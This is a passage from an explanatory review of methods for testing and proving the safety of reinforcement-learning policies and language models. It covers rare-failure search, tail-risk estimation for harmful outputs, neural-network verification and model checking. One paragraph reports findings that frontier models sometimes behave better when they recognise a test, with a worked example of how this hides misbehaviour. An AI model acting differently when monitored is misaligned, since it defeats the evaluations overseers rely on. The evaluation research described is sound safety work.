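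When the spread is large, the estimate is usually too low. A typical day of 100 deliveries by the old robot has a weight below 0.0001, and extremely rare days with huge weights raise the average to 1. Most data sets contain none of those days, so the estimated cost is close to zero and the new policy looks harmless. An unsafe policy can therefore pass a test whose upper bound assumes a normally distributed average, as Berducci and Grosu's does.

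The robot's designer can avoid the problem by weighting each delivery separately, since deliveries don't affect one another. This isn't possible in a long task whose early actions change later states. There, a ratio of visitation densities can replace the product, but only if someone can estimate the densities.

Berducci and Grosu tested their algorithm on balancing a pole on a cart for 200 steps. When the learning rate was too high, an ordinary policy-gradient learner's performance swung widely from update to update, while their checked learner improved almost steadily. With a good learning rate, both worked, but the checked learner was slower.

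### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare enough. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used fewer than 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand. After training, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need more episodes than the training had used to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

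They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the humanoid's initial pose or the shape of a race track. The training data came from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed more often. The tester draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. The search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the median humanoid, and 5 instead of 1,000 on a simulated driving task.

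Such a search finds failures but doesn't show how common they are. To estimate the rate, the tester has to sample difficult starts more often and then correct for the oversampling. If the floor is wet on 1% of days but on half of the test days, each fall on a wet test day should count as a fiftieth of a fall. Uesato and colleagues choose each start with a probability proportional to its normal frequency times the square root of its predicted failure rate, which gives the estimate the lowest variance if the predictions are right. To get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% reliability, they needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

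They also compared 50 humanoid policies from different stages of training. Random testing produced no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method found a policy at least three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the final agent has a new weakness, the predictor can miss it, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

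### Rare outputs of language models

A language model that produces a harmful answer once in a million queries may still produce one every day if it is widely used. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of requests got a harmful one. Over 10,000 random samples, 74% of requests got at least one. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, that alone would make 63% of requests appear to get at least one harmful answer.

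Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with fewer samples by shifting the model's internal activations so that it answers harmfully more often, then reweighting each answer by its probability under the original model. The weight is again a product with one factor per token, so it could vary enormously over a long answer. They limit this variation by blending the altered model with the original and switching back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But harmless-looking rewordings of a request sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

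Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt instead and need no access to the model's internals. They apply an older technique to behaviour that varies by degree, such as extremely long answers. The tester keeps the prompts that produced the most severe answers, say the worst tenth, generates new prompts that do at least as badly, and repeats the process. If three such stages are followed by one in which 20% of answers reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. The method gave estimates for twelve models with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts are random strings of tokens from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the estimates do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The technique also needs a graded score, so Uesato and colleagues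 had rejected it for falls, which either happen or don't.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to more queries than anyone has tested. They first measure the probability $p$ that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. For the worst query, the one with the highest $p$, every tenfold increase in the number of queries tends to multiply $-\ln p$ by a constant. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The constant is 0.75, and the forecast is about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

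In the main tests on requests for dangerous substances, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the errors were very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk. The forecasts extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries, and forecasts for a widely used model may need to extrapolate much further.

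### When use differs from the test

A policy with no recorded failures on one floor may still fail if a new polish later makes the corridor more slippery. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argue that testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare or shifted conditions. This limit is the reason for using proofs that cover all inputs in a region.

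Developers can test a language model under conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Eshra and colleagues describe a method that takes anonymised conversations from a recent deployment, cuts each one off at a certain point, and has the new model write the next reply. Auditors look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and estimate how common each kind is. After release, the developer can repeat the measurement to check the forecast. However, the replayed users were talking to an older model and may ask a more capable one for different things. Eshra and colleagues add that the method, like any direct count, loses precision for very rare behaviour.

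Another problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises its findings that frontier models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of real requests but recognises 90% of test prompts and always behaves well on those. Its measured rate would be about 0.2%, and a larger test would make the designer more confident in that figure without correcting it.

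## Checking a trained policy by proof

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input in a range, because a trained network is a fixed formula and a program can calculate bounds on its outputs. The simplest proofs are step-wise, meaning they concern the actions a policy can choose for a set of inputs, with no model of what happens next.

### Bounding one decision

Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a stop line. Its policy sets the speed, in metres per second, from the distance $x$ to the line in metres:

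$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.1)$$

Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which many networks apply in each neuron. Between 0.2 m and 0.4 m from the line, the speed must stay at or below 0.2 m/s.

The simplest verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the result of each operation. The first term lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. Their difference is therefore at most 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is above the limit, so this bound doesn't prove that the speed stays within it. The true speed is 0.1 throughout. The bound is loose because it combines the first term at $x = 0.4$ with the second at $x = 0.2$, although $x$ can't have both values at once.

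Splitting the range at 0.3 completes the proof. The bound is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the lower half and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in the upper half, so both halves meet the limit. Branch and bound repeats such splits until every piece has an answer.

Better verifiers need fewer splits because they express the bounds as linear functions of the input. For example, when $x > 0.1$, ReLU leaves both terms of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.1)$ unchanged, so the output simplifies to $x - (x - 0.1) = 0.1$. When a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the verifier either encloses the ReLU between straight lines or treats the two cases separately. With 30 such neurons, there can be more than a billion combinations of cases.

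The calculated range contains every true output for the inputs being checked but may be too wide. If it does not overlap the unsafe set, the policy is safe on those inputs. If it lies inside the unsafe set, the policy is unsafe on all of them. If it partly overlaps the unsafe set, the check is inconclusive.

Marzari and colleagues word their definition differently, reporting a violation exactly when the policy's whole output range lies inside the unsafe set. Taken literally, this would clear a policy that sets the speed equal to $x$, even though that policy breaks the limit at every distance in the input range except 0.2 m. At 0.2 m its speed is 0.2 m/s, which the limit allows, so its output range isn't entirely inside the unsafe set.

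Other verifiers search directly for an input that breaks the limit. They give a solver the network and the violation as a set of constraints, and the solver returns either such an input or a proof that none exists. An input that breaks the limit helps with debugging.

Step-wise proofs can also confirm a limit on action probabilities. Suppose the corridor robot's network gives each of the two routes a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of taking the corridor is at most 20% exactly when the corridor's score is at least $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ below the other route's score. Standard verifiers accept this condition because it is linear in the scores.

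### How hard the problem is

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a proof that verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that illustrates why in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It turns logic formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one input per variable. Half of each network evaluates the formula, and the other half rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. An input with the required output exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such formula quickly.

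*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger result than NP-hardness, but it relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. It showed that, under this hypothesis, simply going through all the regions in which a ReLU network is linear is essentially optimal. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. The NP-hardness result still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

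The refutation doesn't make verifiers faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard technique in practical solvers.

Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to how hard typical networks are to verify. The ACAS Xu benchmark contains 45 networks, each with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. The first attempts to verify them took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems in the main track.

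Verifiers are software too, and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place. They hope eventually to require every "safe" answer to come with a proof that a separate program could check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so an output very close to a limit can end up on the wrong side of it.

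### Finding all the unsafe inputs

A designer who wants to repair a policy needs to know where it fails, and one counterexample doesn't show this. Some tools therefore look for the whole region of inputs that lead to unsafe actions. Computing this region exactly is even harder than deciding whether it is empty. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. Marzari and colleagues compare three approximate methods by the share of the unsafe region they found and the time they took:

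| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP had no approximation error in these tests. The other two methods use sampling and had errors of up to 0.5%, but they were faster on every task. All three missed between 9% and 25% of the unsafe region, so an input outside the reported region may still be unsafe. The results are more useful for choosing where to collect training data or apply a filter. The size of a region also doesn't give a failure rate, which depends on how often the policy visits the region.

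### From one decision to a whole trajectory

The speed limit near the stop line doesn't ensure that the robot stops. A policy that always drives at 0.1 m/s has the same outputs as $f$ between 0.2 m and 0.4 m, so it passes the same check. With one decision per second, the robot crosses the line by the fifth step. Only a method that also accounts for the robot's motion can distinguish the two policies.

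| Method | Inputs | What a successful check proves | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise verification | Policy, set of inputs, limit on outputs | The policy respects the limit for every input in the set | Says nothing about later steps |
| Closed-loop reachability | Policy, start states, dynamics, unsafe states | No trajectory becomes unsafe within a fixed number of steps | Bounds widen with each step; few state variables |
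| Model checking | Policy, finite model with probabilities, rule about events | The probability of breaking the rule in the model | Number of states; accuracy of the model |
| Barrier certificate | Policy, dynamics, a function that marks a safe region | The system never leaves the region | Someone has to find a valid function |
| Tree or symbolic policy | A policy made of explicit rules, plus the inputs of another method | The same as that method, often with less work | A proof about a copy doesn't cover the original network |

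### Following all trajectories at once

Closed-loop reachability starts with the whole set of possible start states, $S_0$, and calculates where the policy can take them:

$$S_{i+1} = \{\,\text{next state from } s \text{ under } \pi(s) \;:\; s \in S_i\,\}$$

If no set up to step $n$ contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for $n$ steps from every start state.

The robot's next distance is $x - f(x)$. If it starts between 0.2 m and 0.4 m from the line, it is between 0.1 m and 0.3 m away after one step and between 0 m and 0.2 m after two. In that last range, the speed can be anything from 0 to 0.1 m/s. A verifier that keeps only separate bounds subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance and gets −0.1 m, which would mean the robot has crossed the line. The robot never crosses it, because it slows down over the last 0.1 m. Splitting the range into smaller pieces reduces the error,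 but the piece that touches the line always gives a slightly negative bound. To complete the proof, the verifier has to use the fact that speed equals distance in the last 0.1 m.

Such errors also carry over from one step to the next, so the bounds tend to become less useful as the horizon grows. Marzari and colleagues report that multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks. The method also needs a dynamics model that describes the real system, including its delays and sensor errors.

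### Model checking

In an environment with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a program can calculate the probability that a policy breaks a rule. The policy and the environment together form a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. The program combines this chain with an automaton for the rule. The size of the policy's network has little effect on the calculation, because the program needs only the network's output in each state.

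Take the rule that the robot must stay out of the corridor between a spill alarm and the all-clear. Suppose an alarm closes an open corridor before 10% of deliveries, and an all-clear reopens a closed one before 50%. The robot ignores both signals and crosses on 20% of deliveries. Let $u_k$ and $w_k$ be the probabilities that it breaks the rule within $k$ deliveries when the corridor starts out open or closed:

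$$u_k = 0.9\,u_{k-1} + 0.1\,(0.2 + 0.8\,w_{k-1}), \qquad w_k = 0.5\,u_{k-1} + 0.5\,(0.2 + 0.8\,w_{k-1})$$

Both are zero at $k = 0$. After 100 rounds $u_k$ is about 95%, so the robot almost certainly breaks the rule during a working day. A robot that reads the automaton's state and stays out of a closed corridor has exactly zero probability of breaking it.

Solving the flow condition in the same model, with the policy held fixed, gives the policy's expected costs and visitation density. Model checking can therefore confirm value constraints and density bounds exactly, whereas testing only estimates the costs and densities.

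The results are only as accurate as the model. If 2% of crossings end in a fall instead of the assumed 1%, the robot's chance of at least one fall in 100 deliveries is 33%, not 18%. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

### Learned certificates

Barrier functions, which some filters use, can also replace a long calculation with a one-step check. It is enough to show that the function $h$ is negative in every unsafe state and that no step leads from $h \ge 0$ to $h < 0$. For the stop line, $h$ can be the distance $x$ to the line. Under the policy $f$, the next distance from any $x \ge 0$ is $\max(0,\ x - 0.1)$, which is never negative. The policy that always drives at 0.1 m/s fails the check because it moves from 0.05 m to −0.05 m.

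Such a function is rarely this easy to find by hand, so researchers train a network as $h$. A verifier must then prove that the network meets both conditions everywhere, since a barrier that fails in one small region gives no guarantee. The competition includes a benchmark of this kind, cersyve, which has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It merges the policy, the dynamics and the certificate into one network, so an ordinary verifier can check the whole bounded state space. If the check fails, the policy may still be safe, because another certificate might work.

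A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target, because its value falls at every step until the system gets there. Another benchmark in the competition tests this for a simulated drone. To make the problem easier for verifiers, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A proof about that network applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the network's error.

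### Policies as trees or rules

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the speed is above 0.3, and ends at a leaf with a fixed action. This makes closed-loop reachability easier to analyse. A designer can train a tree directly or train it to copy a neural network. A proof about the tree doesn't cover the network it copied, so the designer has to deploy the tree.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible states as boxes. The verifier cuts each box along the tree's thresholds so that every piece has one action. It then calculates a box that contains all next states of each piece, and discards boxes that lie inside others with the same action. A "safe" verdict is a proof because the boxes cover every possible next state, but they can be slightly too large, so an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm.

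Researchers checked six tree-based policies for CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. All six had nearly the maximum return, and the reward fully reflected the safety limit. None passed the check for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. For one tree, 12 of 100 million random starts led to real failures, so a tester would need about 8 million episodes to expect one failure. Earlier work had verified CartPole trees for only 10 steps, a check that all six would have passed.

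König and colleagues also used failed proofs to improve policies. They traced the unsafe boxes back several steps and started half of the further training episodes there. In CartPole, the average number of verified steps rose from 64 to at least 93, compared with at least 85 when the extra training only used ordinary starts. But the average return dropped from 496 to 423, and no policy reached 200 verified steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, even though CartPole has only four state variables.

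The method did better on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. After the extra training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every possible start, compared with 46 of 60 with ordinary starts. The return rose as well.

### The VIA navigation study

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (May 2026), He, Huang and colleagues tried to add a proof to the evaluation of larger navigation policies. They trained a simulated robot to cross an arena with eight obstacles, using 20 laser distance readings. Each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle had a cost of 1, and coming within 0.4 m counted as a collision. Their method, VIA, limits the CVaR of the cost, here the mean over the worst 10% of episodes. They compared it with six other methods, all built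 on or adapted to TD3.

After training, they went through the states on recorded trajectories and checked each in two stages:

1. A verifier calculated bounds on the robot's forward and turning speeds for sensor errors of up to 0.01.
2. The researchers took the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, which gives nine combinations, and simulated each for one control interval. A state passed if none of the nine led to a collision.

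The safety rate is the share of states that passed. Only the bounds in the first stage are proved. The second stage is a sampled test that looks one step ahead, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

| Method | Limit in training | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| TD7 | None | 12.0% | not reported | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Mean cost | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
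| RCPO | Mean cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA had the fewest collisions and the highest safety rate, while RCPO had the lowest average cost. He and colleagues conclude that average cost misses risks that their check reveals. The two measures rank the policies differently, but TD3's results give reason to doubt that the safety rate is the better guide. TD3 was trained without a safety limit and collided in 15% of episodes, yet it had the second-highest safety rate. RCPO had a lower safety rate than TD3 but collided about a quarter as often.

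The main reason is that the rate counts states, while collisions happen once per episode. A 90-step run that crashes after four failing states still has a pass rate of about 96%. In TD3's crashed runs, 85% of the states passed. Another 8% of its runs neither reached the goal nor crashed, and each could contribute up to 300 states, many perhaps far from any obstacle. Even at a pass rate of 99.1%, more than half of all 90-step runs would contain at least one failing state if such states occurred independently.

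Narrow bounds show that a small sensor error barely changes the action, but the action may still be a bad one. VIA and CVaR-CPO also take the remaining cost budget as an input, and the check kept that budget at its starting value. The budget changes during a run, so the proved bounds may not apply to the input the policy received.

The results on a real robot point the same way. Over 500 trials, VIA's collision rate was 8.0%, up from 1.7% in simulation, while its safety rate went from 99.1% to 99.2%. He and colleagues read the steady rate as evidence that the safety margins held up. It seems more likely that the rate is insensitive to what changed, such as delays in the robot's motors, which the one-step simulation doesn't appear to include. (The 1.7% looks like one collision in 60 runs, so chance may explain part of the increase.)

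A more informative measure would be the share of episodes in which every state passes, or a closed-loop proof for a set of starting positions. Both are difficult because verification takes so much computation. He and colleagues kept the networks' hidden layers to 26 neurons so that the verifier could handle them, and it still took 2.5 seconds per state.

### Memory, attention and several agents

Policies with memory are harder to verify because their actions depend on the past as well as the current input. When the memory is a single number, such as a remaining budget or a running multiplier, a step-wise verifier can treat it as one more input and check the policy over its whole range. A recurrent network stores its history in many numbers with no fixed meaning, and only some combinations of them can occur. Marzari and colleagues explain that current methods cannot determine which ones. A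 verifier may therefore reject a safe policy because of a memory state that no real history produces.

A second difficulty is that transformers, the networks behind language models, compare all parts of their input through attention, which isn't piecewise linear as ReLU is, and their input can have any length. The competition's transformer benchmark uses image classifiers with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, and its properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. In its language benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the proof covers only a small classifier that takes 30 of them as input, not the language model itself. One of the benchmark's two classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A proof for a range of these numbers doesn't show that every rewording of a sentence falls within that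 range.

The number of joint states multiplies with each added agent. If one robot has 1,000 possible states, three such robots have a billion joint states. Marzari and colleagues propose checking each agent separately and counting a violation by any one of them as a violation by the team. They do not settle when this is enough. Suppose two delivery robots each follow the rule that they may enter a narrow corridor only if it looks empty. A verifier could prove that both policies obey the rule for every input, but the robots could still enter from opposite ends at the same moment and collide.
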